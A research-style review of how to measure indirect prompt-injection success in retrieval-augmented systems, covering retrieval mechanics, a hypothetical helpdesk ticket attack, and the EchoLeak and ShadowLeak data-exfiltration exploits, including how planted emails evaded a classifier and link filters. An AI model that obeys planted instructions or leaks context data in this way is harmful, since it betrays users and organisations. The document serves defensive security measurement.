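# Measuring how often prompt injection succeeds in retrieval-augmented systems: repeated trials and single exploit demonstrations

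## How a planted document reaches a model, and what can go differently each time

A retrieval-augmented system is a language model application that searches a document collection and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. Company helpdesks, search assistants and programs that answer questions about a user's email use this design because a language model on its own can draw only on its training data. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, where they connected a text-generating model to a searchable index of Wikipedia. They showed that operators could update what the system knew by swapping the index, without retraining the model.

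An attacker who can add to a retrieval system's document collection can put text in front of the model without access to the model or its user. A planted document is one the attacker has added to the collection that contains hidden instructions or false content. If the instructions reach the model through data it reads rather than through the user's request, the attack is an indirect prompt injection. Such an attack can fail if the search returns other documents, the model ignores the instructions, or the application blocks the action that follows.

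### One question through a company helpdesk

Suppose a company runs an assistant for its staff. Its document collection holds the expenses policy, some IT guides, a shared wiki and several years of support tickets, including tickets opened by outside suppliers. An employee asks, "How do I claim back the monitor I bought for working at home?" Weeks earlier, an attacker opened a ticket that discusses expense claims for home equipment and includes an instruction for the assistant to send staff to a claims form that the attacker controls.

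By the time the employee types the question, the system has already cut every document into passages, often called chunks. *Rag 'n Roll* (De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino, 2024) examines three popular frameworks for building these systems and describes the cutting in detail. The splitter in one of them, LangChain, cuts at line breaks first, then at spaces if a piece is still too long, and finally at the length limit. The paper's default configuration uses passages of 1,000 characters, with 200 characters of overlap between neighbours. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, the guide to a commercial search service, gives defaults of 800 tokens (words or fragments of words) and an overlap of 400. Passages overlap because a cut can fall in the middle of an answer. A cut can also split the planted text, leaving the part that resembles the employee's question in one passage and the instruction in another.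 The search may then return only the passage without the instruction.

An embedding model next turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The result is called an embedding. The employee's question goes through the same conversion, and the system scores each passage $p$ against the question $q$, commonly by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

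$$s(q,p)=\frac{q\cdot p}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}$$

OpenAI illustrates this with the question "When did we go to the moon?" and three candidate sentences. A sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969 scores 65% on meaning and 0% on shared keywords. One about Neil Armstrong scores 43% and 27%, and one about eating a moon cake scores 28% and 40%. A system that keeps the top two would drop the moon cake sentence if it searched by meaning and the lunar landing sentence if it searched by keyword. Many products combine the two methods using weights the developer can change, so the same planted ticket can rank high in one company's assistant and low in another's.

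The retrieval depth, $d$, is the number of passages that the system passes to the model for one query. De Stefano and colleagues use 6 by default. OpenAI's service returns up to 10 results by default, and developers can raise that limit to 50. If the system selects passages by score alone, the planted passage gets through exactly when fewer than $d$ other passages score higher. The attacker's ticket gets in easily if the company has only one short page on expenses, because most of the $d$ places go to weak matches, but it may not get in at all if there are forty genuine tickets about reimbursed monitors. The competing passages also change as staff add and delete documents every week, and OpenAI warns that search results may include content from a removed file for a short period.

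The employee's wording also matters. "Where do I send the receipt for my new screen?" asks for the same help, but it has a different vector and may bring back a different list. Some systems also rewrite the question before searching. In one of OpenAI's examples, a polite request to know the height of the main office building becomes "primary office building height". The older tool described in OpenAI's *Assistants File Search* also broke complex questions into several parallel searches. Where a language model does the rewriting, the same typed question can in principle produce different searches from one run to the next. In OpenAI's newer file search tool, the model decides whether to search at all, and if it answers without searching, the planted ticket is not retrieved.

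Comparing a question with every passage in a large collection is slow (Lewis and colleagues had 21 million passages of 100 words each), so large systems use approximate search, which can miss a passage that an exhaustive comparison would have found. Many systems then re-rank the candidates, using a slower and more accurate model to compare each one with the question again, before cutting the list to $d$. A planted passage that ranked high in the first stage can drop out during re-ranking, or one with a mediocre rank can move up.

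The surviving passages go into a prompt with the developer's instructions and the employee's question. All of this must fit in the context window, the amount of text the model can process at once, and Cloudflare reminds developers to leave room for the answer too. OpenAI's older tool allowed 16,000 tokens of retrieved text for its GPT-4 models, exactly enough for twenty passages of 800 tokens, and could return fewer passages if twenty would exceed that limit. The attacker's ticket may come first, last or in the middle of the passages, and it may or may not be next to the genuine expenses policy.

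Nor do all systems show the model everything together. Lewis and colleagues paired each passage with the question separately and combined the resulting probabilities. De Stefano and colleagues found four patterns in LangChain's documentation:

- The system puts all $d$ passages into a single prompt.
- The model drafts an answer from the first passage and revises it with each later one.
- The model answers from each passage separately, and a further call merges the answers.
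- The model answers from each passage separately and scores each answer, and the system keeps the best.

A planted passage's chance of success differs considerably among these four patterns. In the single prompt, the model sees it alongside the genuine policy and can compare the two directly. In the third pattern, the model may see it with no genuine passage for comparison, but the bad answer then has to survive the merging.

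The last source of variation is the model's own choice of words. A language model writes one token at a time. For each position it computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and the system converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token:

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, which the developer sets. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even, and a low one concentrates them on the most probable tokens. At temperature 0, by convention, the system always takes the most probable token. Suppose the reply reaches a point where it can name either the genuine claims form or the attacker's, and at temperature 1 the model gives the attacker's form a probability of 0.3. About three in ten runs at temperature 1 will then name the attacker's form, and none will at temperature 0. If the probability were 0.6, about six in ten runs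 would name it at temperature 1, and all of them would at temperature 0. Testing at temperature 0 makes runs easier to reproduce but doesn't show how close the two probabilities were.

In the claims-form attack, the model's answer is enough to cause harm. An attacker who wants the assistant to send a file to an outside address also needs the model to call a tool, meaning a function of the application such as sending email. The application has to offer that tool and permit the call, and in some products a person has to approve it.

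### Planted instructions and planted facts

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), a preprint later published in the proceedings of the ACM's AISec workshop. Earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an application that fetches web pages or emails gives the model text written by strangers. They classified what those strangers might do with it, from stealing data to spreading the injection through emails that an assistant sends. The distinction between direct and indirect prompt injection has since become standard, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology covers both in its taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025).

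Prompt injection is possible because the developer's instructions, the employee's question and the retrieved passages all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Developers can mark where each passage begins and ends, and they can train the model to disregard commands inside it. Both measures make the model less likely to obey a planted command, but neither guarantees that it won't, so whether an injection succeeds is a matter of probability.

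A planted document need not contain an instruction. De Stefano and colleagues give the example of Google's Gemini assistant answering questions about Alice's Gmail inbox. An attacker sends her an email containing only the false statement that her colleague Bob has a new address, and when she later asks for Bob's address, Gemini gives her the attacker's. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a survey by Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), classifies this as data poisoning and has a separate category for attacks that use outside data to carry a prompt injection. According to the survey, poisoned text must resemble the query closely enough for the search to return it, and must then be misleading enough to change the answer. Planted instructions must also be retrieved and then change the answer.

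The second hurdle, though, is different for planted instructions and planted facts. A model can in principle refuse every command in a retrieved passage, since a document such as a helpdesk ticket has no authority to give it orders, but it can't reject every fact, because retrieval exists to supply facts. To resist a false address, the model has to compare sources, and sometimes it has only one. A success rate for planted facts is therefore a poor guide to the rate for planted instructions, and vice versa. Researchers' terms don't always make the distinction clear. *Rag 'n Roll* calls its subject "indirect prompt manipulation", but its planted documents contain wrong answers to factual questions.

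### "It can work" and "it works this often"

One recorded success proves that an attack can work. No number of failures refutes this, since the next wording or the next draw of tokens might succeed. EchoLeak, an exploit that security researchers demonstrated against Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, is evidence of this kind. Showing that an attack works in a given share of cases requires counting failures as well as successes and specifying which cases are meant. A developer can learn from a single success that a hole needs closing, but has to measure how often the attack succeeds to know whether a fix made it rarer.

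Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on mock applications they built, and explicitly left measuring success rates to future work. They wrote that this would mean finding out how often users' requests trigger the planted instructions and how consistent the manipulation stays over a conversation, using several generations per prompt and varied prompts and topics. They said their instructions often worked as first written, but gave no count. To avoid publishing live attacks, they also tested Bing Chat on local pages open in the browser, so those tests did not measure whether a search would have found the page.

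Red teams attack a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that red teaming traditionally produced qualitative findings and now increasingly produces attack success rates. Their main example is jailbreaking, in which the user tries to get the model to break its own rules, but they intend the argument to apply more widely.

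A scenario is one fixed combination of user query, document collection, planted document and attacker goal. A trial is one complete run of the system on one scenario, which a judge (a rule, program, model or person) marks as a success or a failure for the attacker. The end-to-end success rate is the share of all trials in which the attacker achieves the goal. A trial in which the search never returns the planted text, such as an attacker's helpdesk ticket, counts as a failure, so the end-to-end rate is the product of the rates at the separate stages.

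By these definitions, running the employee's question again gives a second trial of the same scenario, while rewording it gives a new scenario. Suppose a red team writes 50 versions of the monitor question, runs each 20 times, and records 120 successes in 1,000 trials, an end-to-end rate of 12%. If six of the wordings succeeded in all 20 runs and the other 44 never did, the search probably decides the outcome, and an employee who uses one of those six gets the attacker's form every time. If instead every wording succeeded in two or three of its 20 runs, no wording is safe, and an employee who keeps asking will eventually get the wrong form. The overall rate is the same in both cases, so only the counts per scenario can distinguish them.

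The 12% also describes only those 1,000 runs. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the observed rate from the probability it estimates, which depends on a distribution of attacks, a criterion of success and the test conditions. The company presumably wants to know how often the attack would succeed with the questions employees will ask the helpdesk next month, when the document collection will have changed. Fifty wordings that a red team made up in an afternoon may not represent those questions well, and running each wording another thousand times would not make the sample more representative.

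## What a single working exploit shows

A single demonstration is a report that an exploit worked at least once, without a count of failed attempts. It resembles a medical case report, which describes one patient in detail. Much of the public evidence about indirect prompt injection in commercial products takes this form, including the evidence on EchoLeak.

### EchoLeak

Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mailbox, files, internal sites and chat history. Only people inside the organisation can use it, but anyone can email them. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how Aim Labs, Aim Security's research arm, turned this into an attack.

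Aim Labs planted one email that got past the classifier Microsoft used to detect prompt injections, because it read like workplace guidance for its recipient and never mentioned AI. The email contained instructions for Copilot to find the most sensitive information in its context and send it to the attacker's server as part of a web address.

The attack depended on an employee asking Copilot a question and the search returning the email. Ravia writes that guessing what the victim will ask gives a "relatively poor retrieval rate", because a short email has a single embedding and only questions close to it will retrieve it. Aim Labs therefore wrote a long email covering a range of workplace subjects, so that the system would split it into many passages. The researchers did not know how Copilot's search worked. The only retrieval measurement Ravia gives is a similarity of 0.7 between a text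 and an altered copy of it, which they obtained from an OpenAI embedding model that Copilot may not have used. He reports that Copilot retrieved the long email for questions on various topics, but he doesn't say how many questions they tried or how many failed to retrieve it.

Getting the data out took several designs. Copilot stripped ordinary outside links from its answers. Aim Labs found a kind of link that the filter missed, but the employee still had to click on it. An image would load without a click, but the browser blocked images from unapproved sites. One approved Microsoft service would relay the request if the employee had first accepted an invitation from the attacker, and another would relay it without an invitation. The second service made EchoLeak "zero-click", meaning that the employee has to use Copilot but doesn't have to click on anything. Ravia describes the designs that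 failed but doesn't say whether the final one worked on every run or only on some.

According to Ravia, the attack could leak anything in the model's context, including the chat history, documents fetched for the question, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and the organisation. A later analysis, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), describes the demonstrated chain more narrowly, saying that Copilot retrieved data beyond the malicious email and encoded it in a request that the attacker could observe. A real attacker's gain would have depended on what the employee asked. A question about annual leave might bring in little more than the leave policy, while one about a planned acquisition might bring in the draft contract, but a judge who checks only whether some data reached the attacker would count both runs as successes.

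Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study that draws on Aim Labs' account, dates the first partial fixes to April and the full fix, which Microsoft made on its own servers, to May. Microsoft published the flaw on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue. In the advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft wrote that it had fully mitigated the flaw and that users did not need to do anything, and it marked the flaw as not exploited.

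Neither Ravia nor the full vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), gives the number of attempts. The record consists mainly of a one-sentence description and severity ratings. Outsiders can't measure the success rate now, because Microsoft changed the service for every customer at once and nobody else can run the vulnerable version. Unless Aim Labs or Microsoft kept logs and publishes them, nobody will know how often EchoLeak worked.

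Later writers have sometimes overstated the evidence. The full title of Reddy and Gujral's paper calls EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked against a product in real use. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, list it among the "real-world incidents" that confirm the threat. But Microsoft knew of no victims. Researchers attacked a real product under conditions they controlled, which is good evidence that the flaw existed but doesn't show how often attackers had used it.

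### ShadowLeak

A similar attack, ShadowLeak, targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that carries out long research tasks, when a user had connected it to Gmail and web browsing. The planted document was again an email, with visually hidden instructions to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the researchers reported 100% success in repeated controlled tests.

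That is more than Aim Labs published, but a percentage is hard to interpret without the number of tests. Five successes in five tests are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as low as 48%. For fifty out of fifty, the lower limit is 93%. It is also unclear from the word "controlled" who chose the user's request and what else was in the inbox. If every test used a request that made the agent read the planted email, then the 100% is a compliance rate (the share of trials in which the model carried out the instruction once the text had reached it), not the share of ordinary Deep Research sessions in which the attack would succeed.

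ShadowLeak also shows why "no known exploitation" is weak evidence that an attack is rare. The outgoing request came from OpenAI's servers, so it might never appear in the user's browser or in an employer's monitoring of its machines. An organisation that had lost data this way could have searched its own logs and found nothing.

### Why one success can be enough

Security researchers call a working exploit a proof of concept, and the profession has long accepted one as sufficient grounds for action. This is reasonable because a single success can, for example, refute a vendor's claim that an outside email cannot make its assistant disclose internal files.

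A demonstration also tests the whole attack chain. By trying to complete the attack, Aim Labs found that an approved Microsoft service would carry data to an outside server. An evaluator who only measured how often Copilot followed planted instructions would not have discovered this. Once someone has described the chain, other developers can look for it in their own products. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a short commentary on Aim Labs' report, grouped the attack with similar data thefts that researchers had already shown in a dozen products. He argued from the design of these systems, without needing a success rate, that the danger arises wherever a system combines access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way of sending data out.

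The best argument for acting on one success is that attackers can retry, and sending an email costs almost nothing. Suppose an attack works only 2.5% of the time. An attacker who sends it to 1,000 organisations can expect about 25 successes, and one who makes 100 independent attempts on a single organisation has a 92% chance of at least one success. A vendor would want to fix a flaw that exposes confidential files just as much at a 2.5% success rate as at 80%, so waiting for a precise estimate would only delay the repair. Microsoft's published material on EchoLeak contains no success rate, and it's hard to see what decision one would have changed.

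### What one success leaves open

The custom of accepting one proof of concept developed with software that behaves the same way each time. *Non-Deterministic Nature of Prompt Injection* (Selvi, 2024), written for the security firm NCC Group, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query. A database engine is deterministic, so a tester who sends the same input under the same conditions gets the same response. Selvi then shows a language model resisting an injected instruction on one run and following it when given the identical input again. The instruction in his example is in the user's own message, so retrieval does not cause the variation. Selvi mainly warns against concluding from one failed attack that an application is safe, but his reasoning also implies that a single success is not enough to show that an attack works reliably.

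An apparent success can also be false. Selvi points out that models invent things and that testers can mistake an invention for a result, for instance when a model makes up a list of its secret instructions. A request that reaches the attacker's server proves that the system can send data out. To show that the request carried confidential data, the tester has to compare its contents with a document that was in the collection.

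How much can one genuine success say about the rate? Suppose a red team decides in advance to run one trial, and the trial succeeds. If the true success rate is $p$, the probability of that result is also $p$. The lower end of the exact two-sided 95% interval is the rate at which a result at least this favourable to the attacker would have a probability of 2.5%:

$$P(\text{1 success in 1 trial}\mid p)=p=0.025$$

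A success rate of 100% would produce exactly this result, so the interval runs from 2.5% to 100%. It rules out only an attack that almost never works.

Even that modest conclusion holds only if the team would have reported a failure. Suppose instead that it was prepared to run the attack up to 100 times, stop at the first success and publish only that. The chance of having something to publish is then $1-(1-p)^{100}$, which reaches 2.5% when $p$ is only about 0.025%, a hundredth of the earlier limit. If the team had run all 100 trials and reported one success and 99 failures, the interval would be roughly 0.03% to 5.4%, whereas the success alone is compatible with rates as high as 100%.

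Leaving out earlier failed runs need not be dishonest. Someone looking for a vulnerability changes the wording, the question and the route by which data leaves the system until something works. Most of the earlier runs were attempts at a different attack, so counting them all in one denominator would be misleading. The useful test is to rerun the final version, unchanged, a set number of times. Ravia's account of EchoLeak ends before that step.

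The researcher also chooses the conditions. Chang and colleagues describe several set-ups in earlier experiments that made retrieval certain or nearly so:

- The attacker's text is in the latest email, and the user asks about the latest email.
- The planted document is the only malicious text in a collection built for the test.
- The user's question has to contain special words that the attacker chose in advance.

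A demonstration can use any of these and still accurately show what the model does once it has read the text. It can't show that an ordinary question would have retrieved the text, and Chang and colleagues found that planted text is rarely retrieved unless the attacker has worked on getting it retrieved. Aim Labs did work on retrieval, which puts EchoLeak ahead of many demonstrations. But the same people wrote the email and, presumably, the questions. In the helpdesk example, a red team that has just planted a ticket about expenses for home equipment is likely to ask about those expenses.

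Single successes are no use for comparing products. One success against assistant A and one against assistant B give the same interval for the success rate, 2.5% to 100%, even if attacks succeed nine times in ten against A and one time in twenty against B. A single failure after an update is also weak evidence that the update worked. If an attack works half the time and the update has no effect on it, a tester who runs it once before and once after will still see a success followed by a failure one time in four.

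Developers need to know an attack's success rate to judge some kinds of fixes but not others. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside communications in certain contexts. If such a restriction keeps the attacker's email out of the search entirely, the attack through that email always fails, and engineers can check the restriction by inspecting the system. Retraining a model or improving a classifier only changes the probability that an attack succeeds, and one blocked email doesn't show by how much.

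### How severity scores treat exploits that work only sometimes

Security teams often rank flaws using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which converts graded judgements into a score from 0 to 10. Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3, and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored it at 7.5. According to GCVE's published record, both gave it 3.9 for exploitability, the highest value the formula allows. The 1.8-point gap comes from their judgements of impact and does not reflect how often the exploit works. Microsoft judged that the harm extended beyond the vulnerable component and included some loss of data integrity, and NVD disagreed on both points.

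The score accounts for reliability through a grade called Attack Complexity, which both assessors set to Low. They used version 3.1 of the system, in which Low means that an attacker "can expect repeatable success" (as quoted in CERT/CC's *Attack Complexity*) and High means that success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control. The Eclipse Foundation, which oversees many open-source projects, describes code that works every time as low complexity and an attack that may need multiple attempts as high. NVD changed another flaw, CVE-2024-36304, from Low to High after identifying a race condition, where an attack succeeds only if two operations coincide in the right way.

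By that standard, the Low grade for EchoLeak is debatable. The attacker didn't control the employee's question, the competing documents or the model's choice of words, which supports a grade of High. But Aim Labs designed the email to match many questions, and an employee who uses Copilot every day gives the attack many chances. Deciding between the two grades requires a retrieval rate and a compliance rate. Aim Labs may have given Microsoft more evidence than it published, but neither rate is public.

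Version 4.0 of the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), published by the non-profit organisation FIRST, handles unreliable exploits differently. Attack Complexity now covers only the security measures an attacker has to get around, and FIRST states that the number of attempts doesn't affect it. A new grade, Attack Requirements, covers circumstances the attacker doesn't fully control. It is None if the exploit works in all or most instances, and Present if, for example, the attacker may have to launch it several times against one target. An injection that succeeds one time in ten would seem to be graded Present, as would one that succeeds one time in a thousand, because the grade has only these two values.

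Even these two values aren't straightforward to apply to a retrieval-augmented system. FIRST tells assessors that if an attack needs a specific configuration, they should score the system as though it had that configuration. If the contents of a document collection count as configuration, the assessor should assume a collection in which the planted document ranks high, and the score won't reflect the uncertainty about retrieval. If they count as execution conditions, that uncertainty is a reason to choose Present. The definitions don't make clear which reading is right, so two careful assessors could disagree. They could also disagree about the employee's role. Microsoft and NVD both recorded that EchoLeak needed no user interaction, though someone had to ask Copilot a question. Version 4.0's Passive grade, which covers limited, involuntary interaction with the attacker's material, seems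 a closer fit.

FIRST keeps the grades this coarse because the base score is meant to describe severity, assuming a reasonable worst case and an attacker with perfect knowledge of the flaw. Users can adjust the score for Exploit Maturity, which reflects whether anyone has published exploit code or attacked the flaw. FIRST acknowledges that an exploit may develop from a proof of concept into code that succeeds consistently, but no value of Exploit Maturity records whether it has. The older version has a similar gap. Microsoft's entry for EchoLeak carries the code that STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) spells out as "Unproven", though Aim Labs had demonstrated the attack to Microsoft months earlier. CVE-2025-59252 is another Copilot flaw, and its grades are identical to EchoLeak's, so a reader can't tell from the two entries which exploit was more dependable.

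These entries include a score from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. GCVE lists 7.2% for EchoLeak, and STAR Labs lists 0.5% for CVE-2025-59252. These scores forecast the behaviour of attackers in general, so although they look like success rates, they don't measure how often an attempt would succeed.

Bug-bounty programmes, which pay outside researchers for reporting flaws, may reject a genuine report because staff fail to reproduce it. If an injection works 20% of the time, three attempts will all fail about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%), and ten will all fail about 11% of the time. Requiring the exploit to work in at least half of attempts is a clearer rule, but the programme also needs to fix the number of attempts. An exploit with a true success rate of 40% passes this test 52% of the time with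 four attempts and 24% of the time with twenty.

Rules of this kind also affect which exploits the public hears about. A researcher who expects a sceptical reviewer has good reason to refine an attack until it works nearly every time before submitting it. Published exploits may therefore work more reliably than those most attackers could build, even when nobody has reported the earlier failures.

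## A probability model of the attack

For a planted document to work, five things have to happen in the same run. The system has to index the document, and the search has to return it for the user's question. The planted text then has to stay in the context after any re-ranking or trimming, the model has to obey it, and the application has to complete the action. If $I$, $R$, $C$, $O$ and $S$ stand for these five events, the end-to-end success rate is

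$$P(S)=P(I)\,P(R\mid I)\,P(C\mid R)\,P(O\mid C)\,P(S\mid O)$$

The vertical bar means "given". For example, $P(O\mid C)$ is the probability that the model obeys in runs where the planted text is in its context. The product of the first three factors is the retrieval rate, the share of trials in which the planted text reaches the model's input. The fourth factor is the compliance rate.

The equation requires only that no run can reach a step without passing the earlier ones, and that the attacker can't succeed without the planted text. The steps don't have to be independent. The second condition holds for the helpdesk attack, because an assistant that has never seen the attacker's claims form won't recommend it. It can fail for planted facts, since a model sometimes gives the attacker's wrong answer by itself. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) checked for this by removing planted passages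 to see which wrong answers persisted. It classed 22 of the 27 wrong answers it examined as newly caused by the passages. A red team that tests planted facts therefore needs a baseline, which it can get by asking the same questions before planting anything.

Any of the five factors can be the small one that keeps the overall success rate low. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on assistants that save notes about a user between conversations. A document had to make the assistant save a false note, which corresponds to indexing. A later conversation then had to bring the note back, and the assistant had to act on it. In one set of tests, the note was meant to change an agent's actions and the later request was on a related subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted on the note 60% of the time when it was present, and a separate program retrieved the note 94% of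 the time. But the assistant saved the note in only 5.5% of attempts. The product of the three rates is about 3%, so treating the 60% as an end-to-end rate would overstate the danger for this model about twentyfold. The paper's abstract reports that models acted on the note 60–89% of the time, but its only figures for saving notes are high ones from other models, up to 99.8% for GPT-5.5.

In other systems, attacks mostly fail in the later steps. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) breaks attacks on an email assistant into steps. The assistant's defences caught 49.66% of the submitted emails after retrieval. Another 46.80% got past the defences, but the model then called no tool. Only 0.72% of all submissions were full successes, roughly 1.5% of those that got past the defences. An evaluator who counted every undetected email as a success would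 have reported a rate near 50%. The paper also separates a tool call from a tool call with the right destination and content, because an agent can obey the injected instruction but send the attacker the wrong file.

### Forty helpdesk questions

Suppose a red team tests the helpdesk attack with 40 questions about expenses. It plants the ticket that recommends the attacker's claims form and runs each question 10 times, for 400 runs in total.

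The team confirms that the ticket is in the index and that everything the search returns goes into the prompt, so $P(I)$ and $P(C\mid R)$ are both 1. The search returns the ticket for 12 of the 40 questions. Since neither the collection nor the wording changes between runs, it returns the ticket in all 10 runs of those 12 questions and in no run of the other 28. The retrieval rate is 120 out of 400, or 30%. In 24 of the 120 runs, the assistant sends the employee to the attacker's form, a compliance rate of 20%. The answer itself does the harm, so $P(S\mid O)$ is 1 as well:

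$$1\times 0.30\times 1\times 0.20\times 1=0.06=\frac{24}{400}$$

All 24 successes come from four questions, and the attack succeeds in 6 of 10 runs on each. The other eight questions that retrieve the ticket never produce the attacker's form.

The team could report that the attack succeeded in 6% of runs, or that it succeeded at least once for 10% of the questions (4 of 40). Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, point out that a common version of the attack success rate is of the second kind. It is the share of goals for which at least one of up to $K$ responses passes the judge. A reader who sees only "attack success rate: 10%" can't tell which percentage the team measured or how many attempts it is based on.

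### When separately measured rates don't multiply

The product is exact only if each factor is measured on the runs that passed the previous step, under the same conditions. Suppose the red team had measured compliance by pasting the ticket into the prompt for all 40 questions, including the 28 for which the search never returns it. If the model obeyed in half the runs of those 28 questions, the team would record $24+140=164$ successes in 400 runs, a compliance rate of 41%. Multiplying this by the retrieval rate of 30% gives 12.3%, about twice the true rate. Both measurements are correct, but most of the runs behind the 41% use questions for which the attack can't happen.

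In general, if question $i$ has retrieval rate $r_i$ and compliance rate $c_i$, and bars denote averages over the questions, then

$$\overline{r_i c_i}=\bar r\,\bar c+\operatorname{Cov}(r_i,c_i)$$

The covariance is positive if the model follows the injected instruction more often on questions that are more likely to retrieve the ticket, and negative if it does so less often on those questions. Multiplying the two averages is accurate only when the covariance is close to zero. There is no general reason to expect that, since the similarity between a question and a planted passage can affect both rates.

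Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, show how large the error can be. They attacked a shopping assistant by editing a product's description so that the assistant would recommend that product. The assistant retrieved ten candidates, had a language model re-rank them, and passed the top five to a second step that recommended three. In a "frozen context" test, which copies the design of earlier studies, they put the edited description directly into the candidate list. In the end-to-end test, they added it to the collection, rebuilt the index and ran the search, which could miss it. Each test used 200 queries per search method.

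The table compares the end-to-end rates they measured with their retrieval rate multiplied by their frozen-context success rate. "Instruction override" adds a fixed text telling the model to favour the product, and CORE-Reason uses another language model to write and refine the added text.

| Attack and search method | Retrieved | Success in frozen context | Product of the two | Measured end to end |
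|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction override, keyword search | 50.5% | 41.0% | 20.7% | 12.0% |
| Instruction override, embedding search | 68.0% | 46.0% | 31.3% | 17.5% |
| CORE-Reason, keyword search | 91.0% | 44.5% | 40.5% | 48.0% |
| CORE-Reason, embedding search | 98.5% | 54.5% | 53.7% | 59.0% |

For instruction override the product is almost twice the measured rate, and for CORE-Reason it is too low. The counts for instruction override with keyword search show where the error arises. Out of 200 queries, the search returned the edited description for 101, the re-ranker kept it for 31, and the assistant recommended the product for 24. So the re-ranker kept the description in 31% of the cases in which the search had found it, compared with 65% in the frozen context. The added text had pushed the description down the search results even where it stayed among the top ten. CORE-Reason's text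 overlaps heavily with the user's query, so the search tended to promote it, which the frozen context couldn't capture. Multiplying the rates that Yin and colleagues observed in successive steps of the end-to-end test gives the right answer by construction:

$$\frac{101}{200}\times\frac{31}{101}\times\frac{24}{31}=\frac{24}{200}=12\%$$

Some steps are still worth measuring separately. Pulipaka and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved the false note only 15 times in one part of their experiment, so they would have learned very little about what happens after saving from complete runs alone. They tested the later steps on a balanced set of successfully planted notes and calculated end-to-end rates afterwards.

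They also label some of these rates as estimates, because one factor comes from a different system. They measured how often an embedding search returned the false note, but took the rate at which assistants acted on it from tests in which a language model chose the notes. They justify this by saying the rates were nearly the same. The assumption seems reasonable for related requests, where both methods almost always return the note. It is weaker for unrelated requests in the agent tests, where the embedding search returned the note at least 98% of the time and the language model less than 20% of the time. The language model presumably returned the note when it looked most relevant, and an assistant may be more likely to act on it in those cases.

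### Success within k attempts

Suppose every attempt succeeds with the same probability $p$, and the result of one attempt doesn't change the chances of the next. Each attempt fails with probability $1-p$, so all $k$ fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The probability of at least one success is therefore

$$P(\text{success within }k)=1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p=2.5\%$ and $k=100$, the formula gives the 92% mentioned earlier for an attacker who keeps retrying. Nguyen and colleagues caution that it may not hold when attackers adapt or when requests differ in difficulty.

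The formula greatly overestimates how often the attack succeeds on the helpdesk questions, which differ in difficulty. With $p=0.06$ and $k=10$ it gives $1-0.94^{10}\approx 46\%$, so the attack should succeed at least once in 10 runs on about 18 of the 40 questions. It does so on only four (10%).

The error comes from averaging the 40 success rates before applying the formula, not from bad luck. For each of the four vulnerable questions, $p$ is about 0.6, and the formula correctly gives a probability of more than 99.9% for at least one success in 10 runs. For the other 36 questions the observed rate is zero, and if that is also the true rate, the formula gives zero. The average of these 40 results is 10%, as observed. Averaging the rates first spreads the 24 successes over all the questions, but the second and later successes on a question don't add to the number of questions with at least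 one success.

When success rates differ between questions, using the average $p$ in the formula always overstates the attacker's chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, for any $k$ above 1. The curve $(1-p)^k$ bends upwards, so the average of $(1-p_i)^k$ over the questions is larger than the value at the average $p$. The probability that every attempt fails is therefore higher than the formula suggests. For a given average rate, the attacker's chance is highest when every question is equally vulnerable.

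Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in jailbreaking data, including attacks on Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini with 159 harmful requests. For each request, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The chance of at least one success, averaged across requests, approached 100% much more slowly. They traced this to a small share of requests with extremely low success rates, which limit how fast the average can rise once the easier requests have succeeded.

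They also derived how slowly the average success rate approaches 100%. If the density of requests with success rate $p$ is proportional to $p^{\,b-1}$ near zero, the shortfall from 100% after $k$ attempts shrinks in proportion to $k^{-b}$ for large $k$. With $b=0.5$, an attacker needs four times as many attempts to halve the shortfall. One model, Llama 3 8B, didn't follow this pattern. Every request against it succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, so no group of very hard requests held the average down.

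These attacks were typed by a user, but the argument is arithmetic and applies equally to planted documents. With retrieval, however, some success rates can be exactly zero. If the search never returns the ticket for 28 of the 40 questions, the attack cannot succeed on more than 30% of the questions, however many runs are made.

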